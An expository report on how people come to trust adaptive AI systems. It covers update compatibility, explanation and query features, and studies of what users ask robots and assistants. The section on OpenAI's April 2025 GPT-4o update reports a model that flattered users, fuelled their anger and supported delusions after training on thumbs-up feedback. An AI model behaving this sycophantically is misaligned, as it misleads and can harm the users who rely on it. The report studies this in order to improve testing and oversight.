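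Users' needs change too. Abeywickrama and colleagues mention a mobility device for children with disabilities. As a child's skills develop, the kind, amount and frequency of help they need change. For example, a child who needs steering assistance at five may find that it gets in the way by eight.

Watching a system improve can also raise people's expectations. Someone whose dictation software gets one word in ten wrong will proofread everything and expect mistakes. Once only one word in a thousand is wrong, she may stop proofreading, and then a single wrong word in a contract seems outrageous.

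Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, studied how trust develops when people work with agents of different abilities. Eighty people searched a hidden grid for unusual circles, each time alongside an automated searcher. They had 20 seconds, too little to cover the grid alone, so they benefited from using the searcher's report. Depending on its colour, a searcher reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the unusual circles it had come across. It also followed one of three strategies: sweeping back and forth like a lawnmower, moving at random, or going straight to each unusual circle. After each of 63 trials, participants rated how much they trusted the searcher.

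For one group, the searcher's capability varied from trial to trial while its strategy stayed the same for 21 trials at a time, and for the other group this was reversed. Dekarske and colleagues rescaled each person's trust ratings so that their lowest was 0 and their highest was 1. Average trust was about 0.2 for searchers that reported a fifth of what they found, 0.37 for those that reported half, and 0.53 to 0.57 for those that reported everything. Trust rose with capability, but capability accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in individual ratings.

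Taking earlier trials into account reduced the typical error in predicting average trust from 0.097 to 0.067 in the group whose searchers changed capability from trial to trial, and from 0.062 to 0.048 in the other group. Dekarske and colleagues conclude that trust depends on the order in which people experience good and bad performance.

This is plausible, but everyone in a group saw the trials in the same order, so the model may partly have learned that particular order. The first group's model did slightly worse on the second group than a model that ignored earlier trials. Each searcher's colour also fixed its capability, so no single searcher got better or worse, and the experiment resembles a workplace where different machines take turns more than one where a machine learns.

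Studies of language models are closer to that second situation. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined the chat logs of 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 and then chose to try GPT-4, and it suggests that moving to a new model may prompt people to start exploring again. But earlier research reviewed in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) found that users often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse, and that they tend to assume a new version is an improvement.

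The woman who takes her son to school changed her mind about what the assistant *ought* to do. A defender of the second premise could still say that the changes in this section are mostly in what people predict, and that their views of what a system ought to do hardly change. This is a good point about safety. People have always wanted cars to avoid pedestrians, and such stable views help to explain why safety requirements can last for decades.

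Engineers should keep asking users what they expect and revise the specification accordingly, but a revised specification usually calls for a revised system, which no longer behaves as the old one did in testing. Abeywickrama and colleagues add that a loss of trust may require changes to the specified behaviour of a system that is perfectly safe, and that changes to a specification can later damage trust.

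### Behaviour that no longer matches the tests

A learning system's response to the same input may change over time, so engineers cannot specify the system by listing the right responses. They have two alternatives.

A specification for an adaptive system can constrain how the system learns. For a delivery robot that learns its own routes, it might require the robot to learn only from completed deliveries, to change a route only after ten better trips, and to keep the old route in case the new one fails. A specification can also limit the robot's behaviour, whatever the robot learns. For example, it might forbid the robot to exceed 6 km/h or to cross a road at a red light.

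Abeywickrama and colleagues argue that most conventional processes are based on the assumption that engineers can state the requirements completely before a system goes into operation. They list several aircraft standards and regulations, including DO-178C for airborne software. None of them covered the machine-learning systems that engineers were developing to help drones fly autonomously in uncertain conditions. They call for certification that continues while a system is in use.

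Test results for the old version can still be useful after a change. Suppose the old version fails on a fraction p of occasions, and the new version acts differently on a fraction c. Where the two act alike, the new version fails only if the old one did, so its failure rate is at most p + c. If failure-free trials have put p below 1%, and a comparison shows that the versions differ on fewer than 2% of occasions, the new failure rate is below 3%. The comparison takes little work because engineers can run both versions on the same inputs without knowing the right answers.

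But if an update changes a fifth of the responses, engineers can conclude from the old results only that the new failure rate is below 21%. For a language model, whose wording varies from one run to the next, they must also decide when two answers count as the same. If a system never stops learning, they would have to keep repeating the comparison.

The best defence of the third premise is that the important behaviour can stay fixed even if the rest changes. Engineers can put a speed limit in a separate component that doesn't learn, so tests of the limit stay valid while the robot adapts. They can add run-time monitors for rules that no simple component can enforce. Abeywickrama and colleagues also want checks during operation, and regard design-stage checks as only a partial solution.

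This protects system trust well but does much less for operational trust, because most of what a user expects concerns behaviour within the limits. The delivery robot might learn, for example, that it can save two minutes by leaving parcels at the back gate. It still obeys the speed limit and every red light, so the monitor detects no violation, but the customer expected the parcel at the front door. The engineers could add a rule about front doors, but they would first have to know that customers cared about this, so the difficulties with the first premise return.

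Users may not be able to tell whether a system has changed. As *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) points out, they typically have no record of what an update to a language model altered. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community about AI companions, found many complaints that a companion's personality had drifted although its model version had not changed. Some of these users may have noticed an unannounced change. Others may have seen ordinary variation between answers, or their own expectations may have changed.

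### Update compatibility

An update can make a system more accurate but harder to use well. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor who works with an AI system that predicts whether patients will return to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a system that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about these mistakes, so she may make wrong decisions about some elderly patients.

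In software engineering, an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. By analogy, Bansal and colleagues define the compatibility of an AI update as the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right:

compatibility = (cases both models get right) / (cases the old model gets right)

In an invented example, the old model is right on 80 cases out of 100 and the new one on 90, but the new one is right on only 72 of the 80 that the old one got right.

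| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old model right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Old model wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Suppose an update raises a model's accuracy from 80% to 90% on 100 cases, but the new model is right in only 72 of the 80 cases the old one got right, a compatibility of 0.90. A user who has learned exactly where the old model goes wrong accepts its answers in those 80 cases and does the other 20 herself, without mistakes, so all 100 come out right. If she works the same way after the update, she accepts eight wrong answers, and only 92 cases come out right even though the model is more accurate.

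Her loss looks larger if mistakes are expensive. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for working out the answer themselves. At these rates, the user in the example earns $3.20 before the update and $1.60 after it. Someone who knew nothing about the model and accepted every answer would earn $2.00 after the update, so relying on her knowledge of the old model now leaves her worse off than knowing nothing. If she learned where the new model goes wrong, she could earn $3.60.

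In this example, a compatibility of 0.90 can occur without any carelessness. If the new model's errors were unrelated to the old model's, the new model would be right on about 90% of any group of cases, including the 80 that the old model got right. To raise compatibility above that level, developers have to make the new model's errors overlap with the old model's.

In the experiment, people recruited online decided whether box-like objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The correct answers were random, so participants could not learn the task itself, but they could learn when Marvin went wrong. At first, for instance, it might be wrong about every blue square object. Halfway through 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some people, it was now wrong about only some of the objects it had been wrong about before, such as small blue squares. For others,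 it began to make mistakes where it had been right before.

The compatible update improved the joint results of people and the AI. The incompatible one made them worse than no update, even though the AI, Marvin, had become more accurate. People's results stabilized as they learned the new pattern of errors, so the harm need not last. But the game isolates this effect because players could not judge the objects by looking at them. A doctor can often see that a prediction is odd, and may catch some of the new errors.

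Ordinary training does not favour compatible updates. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second models performed better, but their compatibility with the first ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. The researchers therefore proposed an extra penalty during training for errors on examples that the old model had got right. Developers could gain some compatibility this way with little loss of performance, though high compatibility reduced performance more.

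The compatibility score counts every case that the old model got right, even if nobody relied on it there. Bansal and colleagues also define a narrower version that counts only the cases where a particular user trusted the old model. If the user in the example had trusted it on just 50 of the 80 cases it got right, and the eight new errors all fell among the other 30, the update would not have harmed her. A developer with millions of users can hardly work this out for each of them, so the broader score is useful.

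More recent research has found the same problem in language models. A "negative flip" is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) found negative flip rates that reached more than 60% on some tasks, with more flips when the update improved performance less. Training an additional component for compatibility reduced the rate while keeping most of the gains.

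Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, examined five updates to small open-weight models, including the step from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. Average accuracy rose by between 4 and 20 percentage points in every case. But Qwen3 answered that the loudest animal on Earth is the howler monkey, when Qwen2.5 had correctly chosen the blue whale. On one set of 164 programming problems, the old models solved between 43 and 125, and the new models failed on 10 to 17 of those. Compatibility, the share of problems solved by the old model that the new one also solved, was therefore never above 0.92.

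Sheng and Lu tried to predict which correct answers would become wrong after a model was updated. Their negative flip rate is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model gets wrong, so it equals one minus compatibility. On multiple-choice questions, these flips were concentrated where the old model's confidence had been low. This was less true of mathematics and even less true of programming, so a user who relied on a model only when its confidence seemed high would not have been protected from flips. No single signal predicted flips best on every task. The new model's confidence was the best warning on multiple-choice questions, while on harder mathematics and programming, comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same text more often improved the prediction.

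They also tried having the old model answer the 10% of questions most likely to flip. This repairs some flips but loses some of the new model's improvements. Only one of the three cases they discuss showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, or about three of the 164 programming problems. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to the largest ones. The method also requires the developer to keep the old model running.

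### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Compatibility scores cover only answers that are right or wrong. An update can also change the way a model responds, as happened in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT.

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of its model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that the model praised virtually any idea and supported delusions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

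Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which compare versions among real users, the small number of people who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the new version because users had responded well, and later said this was the wrong decision.

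The new version failed its users and also broke its specification, since OpenAI's published Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy. OpenAI's checks before release included no specific test for sycophancy. Anyone who trusted the model to follow the Model Spec because it had passed its evaluations was relying on tests that didn't cover this principle.

The users' approval is also weaker evidence than it seems. Among other changes, the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B tests counted the same kind of feedback. A model trained to earn thumbs-up will probably do well in a test that counts them, whether or not it helps users.

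OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Specifications that constrain the learning process can run into the same problem, because engineers who approve each change separately may still get a combination that none of them would have approved.

Users' expectations seem to have changed as well. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. Someone might enjoy hearing that her business plan is brilliant, but she may start to doubt the praise after hearing it about ten different plans. A short test would have recorded only her first reaction.

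The model's name stayed the same. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it didn't announce it proactively, and its release notes gave too little information about the changes. Suppose a user had learned over several months that GPT-4o praised her better ideas more than her worse ones. On 23 April its praise was still some evidence that an idea was good, but three days later it was hardly any, and she had received no notice of this.

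OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even if A/B tests looked good. It also said it would announce subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It added that no single default personality could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. Some of them still grew attached to GPT-4o. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in early 2026, and *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examines Keep4o, a movement of users who wanted it to stay.

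*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of how Reddit users react to new models, recommends that companies keep established models available during a transition where possible. Users who rely on the old version could then move after they have had time to learn how the new one behaves. In April 2025, this might have let people switch back at once instead of waiting for OpenAI to restore the old version, but only if they had known the version had changed.

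## Questions a system should be able to answer

A language model has no record of how its previous version behaved unless someone supplies one. So if a ChatGPT user suspected in April 2025 that GPT-4o had changed and asked it, the answer would have been a guess.

A query feature lets a user ask a system what it did, why, or what it will do next. Engineers have to decide early which questions to cover, because a system can't answer a question if it didn't keep the records needed to answer it.

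### Answers in the user's terms

Palmer and colleagues call their main query feature Semantic Question and Answer. An operator asks something like "Why did you do XYZ?", and the system answers in the operator's language, using concepts from the ConOps.

Suppose a passenger in the swerving car asks why it changed lanes. The car's motion control would probably use hundreds of inputs, and the feature has to pick the one that matters to her and explain it in ordinary words. "An accident occurred up ahead" would be enough. A programmer might prefer "Line 40 of subroutine XYZ said to change lanes," which might be equally true, but it would mean nothing to her.

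The best answer to why the car swerved depends on what the passenger already knows as well as on what caused the swerve. An engineer might look for inputs without which the car would have stayed in its lane. The collision is one, and the gap in the next lane is another, since without it the car would presumably have braked instead. The passenger can see the gap but doesn't know about the collision, so the answer should mention the collision. Palmer and colleagues expect the part of the software that extracts such answers to be tightly coupled to the control system.

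They also say that engineers must test a system's answers for reliability and validity, as they would a human's. Roughly, answers are reliable if the same question about the same event always gets the same answer, and valid if they give the information requested. If a car explained every manoeuvre with "I did it for your safety", its answers would be reliable but not valid, because they wouldn't explain why it chose a particular manoeuvre.

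### Why engineers must record reasons during design

A system can explain its requirements only if somebody has recorded the reasons for them. Palmer and colleagues want engineers to record a rationale for every requirement, from those the customer imposed down to those the engineers derived themselves. Few programmes record these rationales in a form that software could reuse.

Suppose a bomb-disposal robot won't lift a 9-kilogram package because a requirement limits its load to 8 kilograms. If the engineers recorded only the requirement, the robot can report only the limit. If they also recorded that heavier loads had tipped the robot over on slopes, it can report that too, and the operator can consider whether it matters on level concrete. Without that record, the reason could be lost within ten years as the engineers who knew it retire.

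The Trust V is a scheme for building such things into a system at the right time. Palmer and colleagues draw it as a second, thinner V beside the usual V of systems engineering. Its left leg contains the features and records that engineers add to support trust, and its right leg contains the tests that use them. The right leg extends into the period of operation, because operational trust develops when people work with the finished system and can use the same features.

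In practice the Trust V is a spreadsheet. Its 18 rows are the things about a system that people may need to trust: the nine attributes of automation, eight attributes from the Department of Defense's definition of autonomy, and whether the system can safely work in combination with others. The columns are stages of development, and the cells list methods. For a system that will work in uncertain surroundings, the team might predict threats to the mission before writing requirements, then require the system to measure its own confidence, and analyse the reliability of its sensors during design. Semantic Question and Answer applies to most rows and appears under verification, validation and operation. Engineers can skip rows that don't apply, such as the ability to handle an adversary if the system will never meet one.

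Palmer and colleagues found no methods for operational trust in some columns of the spreadsheet, including the one for the transition process, when a finished system goes into service. This gap is odd because many operators will first encounter the system then. The spreadsheet also doesn't show how much trust each method adds or what it costs. They leave the question of how to build in "sufficient but not excessive trust" to later work.

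The scheme's most important claim is that operational trust can impose requirements that the mission does not. A bomb-disposal robot can complete its mission without remembering the routes it rejected. But if it takes a longer route when time is short, its operator may well want to know why it didn't go through the car park. To answer, the robot needs a record of the routes it rejected and why. Requirements derived only from the steps of the mission would not include that record, and Palmer and colleagues think that adding question answering to a finished system is likely to be prohibitively expensive.

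Engineers would also get some use from the feature. A tester who sees the robot take a longer route will wonder why, as the operator does, and built-in answers could save her from reconstructing the decision from the code.

### Chatter

Palmer and colleagues built a prototype of a simpler feature, Chatter, which sends operators messages without waiting for a question. The messages are intended to give operators information "they would like to know, if they knew to ask".

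Chatter is for systems with layered control, in which each layer makes its own decisions and passes the results to the next. The upper layers might choose a goal while the lower ones read sensors and run motors. When something changes in one layer, Chatter reports the change and traces its cause back through the others. In an abstract example, a state changes in layer 3 because a state changed in layer 4, which changed because a temperature in layer 5 reached its threshold of 20 degrees.

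The operator chooses how far back the explanation goes. At one step, the message would mention only layers 3 and 4, while a second step would include the temperature. She also chooses which layer the messages come from and how often they arrive, for example after every event, after every tenth event, or as a summary every ten minutes.

Chatter also monitors several streams of data inside the system and calculates statistics for each. It alerts the operator when a value lies more than a certain number of standard deviations from the mean, and she chooses that number. If readings follow a normal distribution, about one in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. Ten streams with one reading a second would then produce nearly a hundred alerts an hour when nothing was wrong. A threshold of four standard deviations would reduce this to about two an hour, but Chatter would no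 longer report some real changes.

Palmer and colleagues tried Chatter in Matlab, on top of a prototype naval system for detecting attacks by swarms of small boats. Potential users tested the system with and without Chatter, and said that Chatter gave them more confidence in the system and that they wanted to have it. The team takes this as validation of its approach, but doesn't report how many people took part or whether the extra confidence was justified.

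Palmer and colleagues suggest that an operator who learns that an input was unusual might decide to disregard the resulting output. That is sensible if the most likely cause is a faulty sensor. But swarm attacks are rare, so the readings they produce will probably be unusual too, and an operator who followed the advice might dismiss a real attack. She most needs to know whether an unusual value comes from a faulty sensor or a real change at sea, and an alert that the value is unusual doesn't distinguish between them.

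### Predicting what the system will do

Chatter reports events that have already happened. Another feature, future scenario prediction, lets an operator ask "What will the system do next?" Palmer and colleagues describe two ways to build it.

In one approach, the system takes its current state from live data, runs a set of simulations from there, and summarises the results as probabilities. For example, it reports a 30% chance that the outside temperature will fall by more than 5 degrees in the next ten minutes and, if it does, an 80% chance that the battery will be too low for the last phase of the mission.

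Suppose the system runs 1,000 simulations. The temperature falls that far in 300 of them, and the battery runs too low in 240 of those 300. The operator might conclude that she has a 24% chance of not finishing, but this leaves out any failures in the other 700 runs. If the battery also runs too low in 70 of those, the total is 310 runs, or 31%. A good summary would give her both the 31% overall chance of not finishing and the 80% chance if the temperature falls that far.

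More simulations make the percentages steadier, but they can't correct a model that is wrong about the battery. Engineers could check whether the model is calibrated by comparing its past warnings with how the battery then performed. They would have to leave out missions that the operator cut short because of the warning, since nobody knows how those would have ended.

The other method looks for points where a constraint in the system's layered control starts or stops applying, because the system's behaviour changes there. The system might report that if the temperature falls by more than 10 degrees, the auxiliary heater will start and the mission will be 30 minutes shorter. This requires no estimate of how likely the fall is, and an operator who has better weather information than the system can supply her own.

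Either kind of answer could include a recommendation, such as skipping a task to save power. If the system learns during the mission, the simulation also has to include that learning. Otherwise it predicts what the system would do if it learned nothing more.

### What CALO's users wanted to ask

The Raytheon features came mostly from engineers' ideas of what operators would ask. In *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents*, Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton (2008) instead asked people who had used CALO, an office assistant that learned from its users.

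CALO already had a system, ICEE, that turned formal justifications of CALO's actions into explanations for ordinary users. McGuinness, Glass and colleagues (2007), who describe it in *Explaining Task Processing in Cognitive Assistants that Learn*, thought an assistant should be able to tell its user why it was acting as it was. It should also give her grounds to trust that its knowledge of a task reflected standard practice and that it was applying this knowledge appropriately. An assistant can know the standard practice and still apply it inappropriately, for example by following the standard procedure for booking a trip that its user has already cancelled.

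The study had 14 participants, some of whom had used CALO for a day and others for about two weeks. Each then took part in a 40-question interview. When asked what questions they would like CALO to answer, the participants made 34 requests in all, 16 of which were for the four most popular questions. An assistant that could answer those four would have met 47% of the requests. The other 18 requests were for less popular questions, so adding an answer to any one of these would have helped fewer people.

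Participants also complained of being ignored. They had made an effort to teach CALO something, then saw no sign that it had made any difference. A user in this position can't tell whether the assistant failed to store her preference, stored it wrongly, or stored it correctly but overrode it for some reason. She should repeat herself in the first case, correct the entry in the second, and possibly leave things alone in the third.

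Another complaint was that CALO gave feedback at the wrong level of detail. Chatter's settings are one answer, but the user has to find the right level herself, and that level probably changes with the task. Someone who normally wants to hear only that a meeting is booked may want to see every step when the assistant has booked the wrong room.

The study was small, its participants all worked for one employer, and some had helped to build CALO. People who know how an assistant works may ask different questions from those a newcomer would ask. CALO was also a prototype, so some of the frustration may have come from faults that a finished product wouldn't have had. The complaints are believable, but the study can't show how common they would be among office workers in general.

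### What people would ask a household robot

*What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025) collected a much larger set of 1,893 usable questions and sorted them into 12 categories. The study showed 100 people recruited online a selection from 15 videos and 7 written reports of robots doing housework. For each, participants wrote questions that the robot should be able to answer and rated the importance of their own questions from 1 to 5.

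The largest category, with 21.4% of the questions, was about details of what the robot had done, such as which ingredients it had put in a salad. The table lists seven other categories and their average importance, adjusted for differences between participants and between scenarios.

| Category | Example | Share of questions | Importance |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Potential issues | What happens if you drop a piece of clothing? | 6.1% | 4.01 |
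| How the robot knows things | How do you know if an item is dishwasher friendly? | 6.4% | 3.95 |
| Assessment of its own work | Is the food cooked enough to be safe? | 10.7% | 3.86 |
| Abilities | Can you do that faster? | 12.6% | 3.64 |
| Time | How long did it take to tidy the room? | 6.5% | 3.63 |
| Why | Why did you put the eggs in the fridge? | 9.8% | 3.58 |
| Mental states | Did you enjoy the task? | 6.2% | 3.53 |

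Research on explainable robots has focused mostly on why-questions. But here they made up less than a tenth of the total and ranked second from last in importance, even though the instructions asked for questions in which the robot "has to explain itself and its behavior". People cared more about what could go wrong and how the robot would handle it, which is close to the purpose of future scenario prediction.

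But this result doesn't justify neglecting why-questions. The gap between first and last place is only about half a point on a five-point scale. The participants also weren't living with the robots, and most of the robots they saw were performing well. Somebody whose robot has just thrown away her milk may rate "why?" higher than somebody watching a demonstration would. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest that users' questions may change with repeated use, from what the robot can do to why it is behaving unusually.

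The way people learn about a robot's work also affects what they ask. Questions about task details made up 36% of those prompted by written reports, but only 16% of those prompted by videos, which already showed the details. A user who comes home to a list of completed chores therefore needs different answers from one who watched the robot work. Experience also seems to matter, as participants with little experience of robots asked more about simple facts, while those with more experience asked more about potential difficulties. The more experienced group had only 24 people, though, so the exact differences are uncertain.

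### What robots and language-model agents can answer

Language models have made it much easier to produce a fluent answer to any of these questions, but a model needs the right information about the robot to answer accurately. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that without it, the model may produce statistically likely text unrelated to what the robot did.

A system by Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues stores a robot's execution logs in a database. When a user asks a question, the software retrieves the relevant entries and a language model summarises them. The user can learn what happened and when, and also why if the robot logged a reason, but logs of past tasks don't by themselves show what the robot would do if a cat jumped onto the worktop. Gebellí and colleagues (2025) focus on the person asking. Their software builds a profile of the user from past conversations, so that the explanation fits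 what the user already understands.

To answer questions about its abilities, a robot needs a list of them or a model that can predict which tasks it would complete. To answer a question such as "Is there any milk left?", it may have to go and look. According to Wachowiak and colleagues, a robot can't assess how well it did a task unless it has some understanding of what its user expected. If it compares its work only with its specification, it might report that it tidied a desk perfectly even though the user can no longer find her passport.

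The same reasoning applies to agents built on language models. Suppose the scheduling assistant is one, and it shows its user a log of its actions, a plan for the current task and a list of the preferences it has stored. The user can check the log to see what the assistant did, and the plan to see what it will do next, provided that it follows the plan. The list shows what the assistant has learned about the user. Such a list would have helped CALO's frustrated users with part of their problem, because they could have seen whether the system had stored their preferences.

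None of the three shows why the assistant did something. The log may show that the assistant read an e-mail at 10.02 and moved a meeting at 10.03, which suggests a reason but doesn't establish one. The stored preferences may include "no meetings before 9.30 on Mondays", although the assistant has just booked one for 9. To explain that booking, the assistant would need a record of which preferences it consulted at the time. As in testing, the log should come from software outside the model.

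### Questions in a technical standard

Some of these questions are now part of a standard for autonomous systems. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe the draft in *IEEE P7001*, and IEEE (2022) published the final version. The draft sets separate levels of transparency for five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers.

For a robot's users, level 1 is a manual that explains how the robot will behave in different circumstances, and level 2 is an interactive version of that manual. At level 3 the robot can answer "why did you just do that?", and at level 4 it can answer "what would you do if…?" In 2021, Winfield and colleagues considered levels 3 and 4 to be beyond the state of the art in robotics.

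Accident investigators use the robot's logs rather than conversation with it. At level 2 the robot logs its sensor readings, the commands it received and its movements. At level 3 it also logs its high-level decisions, and at level 4 it adds its reasons for them.

The levels for different groups are independent, so a robot could reach level 3 for users without reaching level 4 for investigators. Such a robot could explain its actions but would keep no lasting record of its reasons. The standard requires explanations to be honest, so a made-up reason wouldn't comply, but without that record an assessor could confirm that the robot gives explanations and still have trouble checking whether they are honest. Developers who want the "why" function would benefit from building the investigators' log first.

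Not every robot needs these functions. Winfield and colleagues describe a fictional company that designs a hospital vacuum cleaner and leaves out both, because the machine has few behaviours and can indicate them with lights and sounds. The company still has to record its reasons, which seems a good habit for any team that decides against a query feature.

### Which answers support which kind of trust

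The table below is this report's own synthesis. It matches each question with the evidence a good answer needs and the kind of trust the answer mainly supports.

| Question | Evidence needed | Kind of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Which rule applied? | The requirement in force and the logged inputs that triggered it | System trust |
| Did you stay within your limits? | Records from a run-time monitor | System trust |
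| What did you do? | An action log that the system can't alter | Either |
| Why did you do that? | A record of the decision, with the rule or the user's goal behind it | Either |
| What will you do next? | The current plan, or simulations from the current state | Operational trust |
| What would you do if…? | Simulations of the case the user describes | Operational trust |
| What have you learned about me? | Stored preferences, with their dates and origins | Operational trust |
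| What has changed since last month? | A comparison of the two versions on the user's own kinds of task | Either |

The answer to "Which rule applied?" supports system trust because it lets someone compare the system's behaviour with its specification. Lyons and colleagues describe a proposal by a Department of Defense working group that would also help answer whether the system followed the rule. An autonomous system would carry certain constraints as "run-time contracts", check its own behaviour against them, and report the result to its operator. She could not learn from either answer whether the rules suited her purposes.

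"What will you do next?" supports operational trust because the user can compare the answer with her own prediction and decide whether to step in. A tester could ask a robot the same question to check whether its next move would break a rule, so the last column shows only the main use of each answer.

The answer to "Why did you do that?" can support either system trust or operational trust. The scheduling assistant booked a meeting for 9 a.m. on a Monday, when its user takes her son to school. If it replies that 9 a.m. was the earliest slot free in everyone's calendar, it shows that it followed its specification, which supports system trust. The user may be no happier, because she now knows that the assistant will do the same next Monday. If it instead replies that it had no information about the school run and asks whether to avoid that time in future, it supports operational trust, provided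 that it then does avoid it. A developer who considers only the first kind of answer could build an explanation feature that meets its specification but annoys users.

An adaptive system also has to explain each decision using the version that made it. Suppose a user asks in March why the assistant made a booking in January, and the assistant has learned a good deal since. If the software runs the current assistant to produce its answer, it will explain a decision that the March version would have made. A correct answer requires a record of what the assistant had learned by January, and an engineer who adds the "why" button in March can't collect that record afterwards.

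The question "What have you learned about me?" poses a particular difficulty because someone other than the user may be asking. Winfield and colleagues mention a toy robot whose explanations might reveal personal information about the child who owns it. Similarly, an office assistant that explains to a colleague why a user's meeting was moved might disclose the user's medical appointment. The assistant could truthfully say only that the time was unavailable, which would probably be all the colleague needed.

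GPT-4o's users needed an answer to the last question in the table. A single accuracy figure wouldn't be much use. To warn the hypothetical doctor who relied on her old system for elderly patients, the developer would have had to compare the two versions on each group of patients she saw.

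## What explanations do to users' trust

Developers often add explanations to a system because they expect them to build trust, which can mean three different things. Suppose a bomb-disposal robot stops and tells its operator why. She may say that she trusts it more, predict better where it will stop next, or become better at deciding when to overrule it. Any of these can happen without the other two, and a higher trust rating on a questionnaire doesn't by itself make her better at the job.

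### Can explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes?

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, asked whether explanations help a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. Many earlier studies had found that people made more accurate decisions when an AI explained its advice. But in all eight they tabulated, the AI alone was more accurate than the person and AI together. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy by themselves and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone scored 87.0%. The explanations may have improved people's accuracy only by persuading them to defer to the more accurate AI.

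Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people were. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. In two of them, participants decided whether a review of a beer or a book was mostly positive or negative, and in the third they answered logic questions from the law school admission test. Each person who judged reviews saw 50, and the AI classified 84% of them correctly. These participants earned 5 cents for each correct answer and a bonus if they scored above 90%, which they couldn't do by accepting everything the AI recommended.

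About 100 people worked under each condition. Some had no AI, others saw the AI's recommendation and confidence level, and the rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was a highlighted passage supporting the recommended answer, sometimes with another supporting the opposite answer. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument.

In all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. But explanations did not significantly improve their performance over showing the AI's confidence. On beer reviews, unaided people scored 82% and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw highlights supporting the recommended answer scored 88%.

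These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. People became more willing to accept the AI's advice but no better at judging whether it was correct.

A little algebra shows how these effects can cancel out. Let a be the share of the AI's recommendations that are right. Suppose explanations raise acceptance of right recommendations by r percentage points and of wrong ones by w. If there are only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation gets the right answer, so

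change in accuracy = a·r − (1 − a)·w

If an AI is right 84% of the time, and users start accepting its right recommendations 1 percentage point more often and its wrong ones 5 points more often, their accuracy would rise by only 0.04 points (0.84 − 0.80). A developer who looked only at accuracy would see almost no effect, although over-reliance had risen by 5 points.

The formula may also explain why earlier studies found benefits. If explanations raise acceptance by the same amount d whether the AI is right or wrong, users' accuracy changes by (2a − 1)·d. For an AI that is right 87% of the time, as in the study of hotel reviews, 10 points more acceptance would mean 7.4 points more accuracy. An explanation that only persuaded people to accept the AI's answers more often would therefore look helpful, even if it didn't help them recognize when the AI was wrong.

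Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about these, people who saw highlights for its recommendation scored 5% higher than people who saw only its confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned from them to rely on the AI less. If so, explanations may do less harm where users can check the answer.

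### Stated trust

People can like explanations that don't improve their decisions. After the beer task, 70% of participants who had seen explanations written by a human expert said the AI's assistance had helped them, compared with 57% of those who had seen only the AI's confidence. The participants who had seen explanations were not significantly more accurate.

Explanations seem to have a real but small effect on the trust users report. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies, most of which measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. Squaring this gives 0.04, so explainability accounted for only about 4% of the variation in trust. The results varied considerably between studies.

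Users' trust may also depend partly on who made the system. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna that developed a tool to show residents their carbon footprints. Residents appreciated the detailed explanation of how the tool calculated the footprints, but it had little effect on whether they intended to use the tool. They trusted the tool largely because they believed that researchers, rather than a profit-seeking company, had built it.

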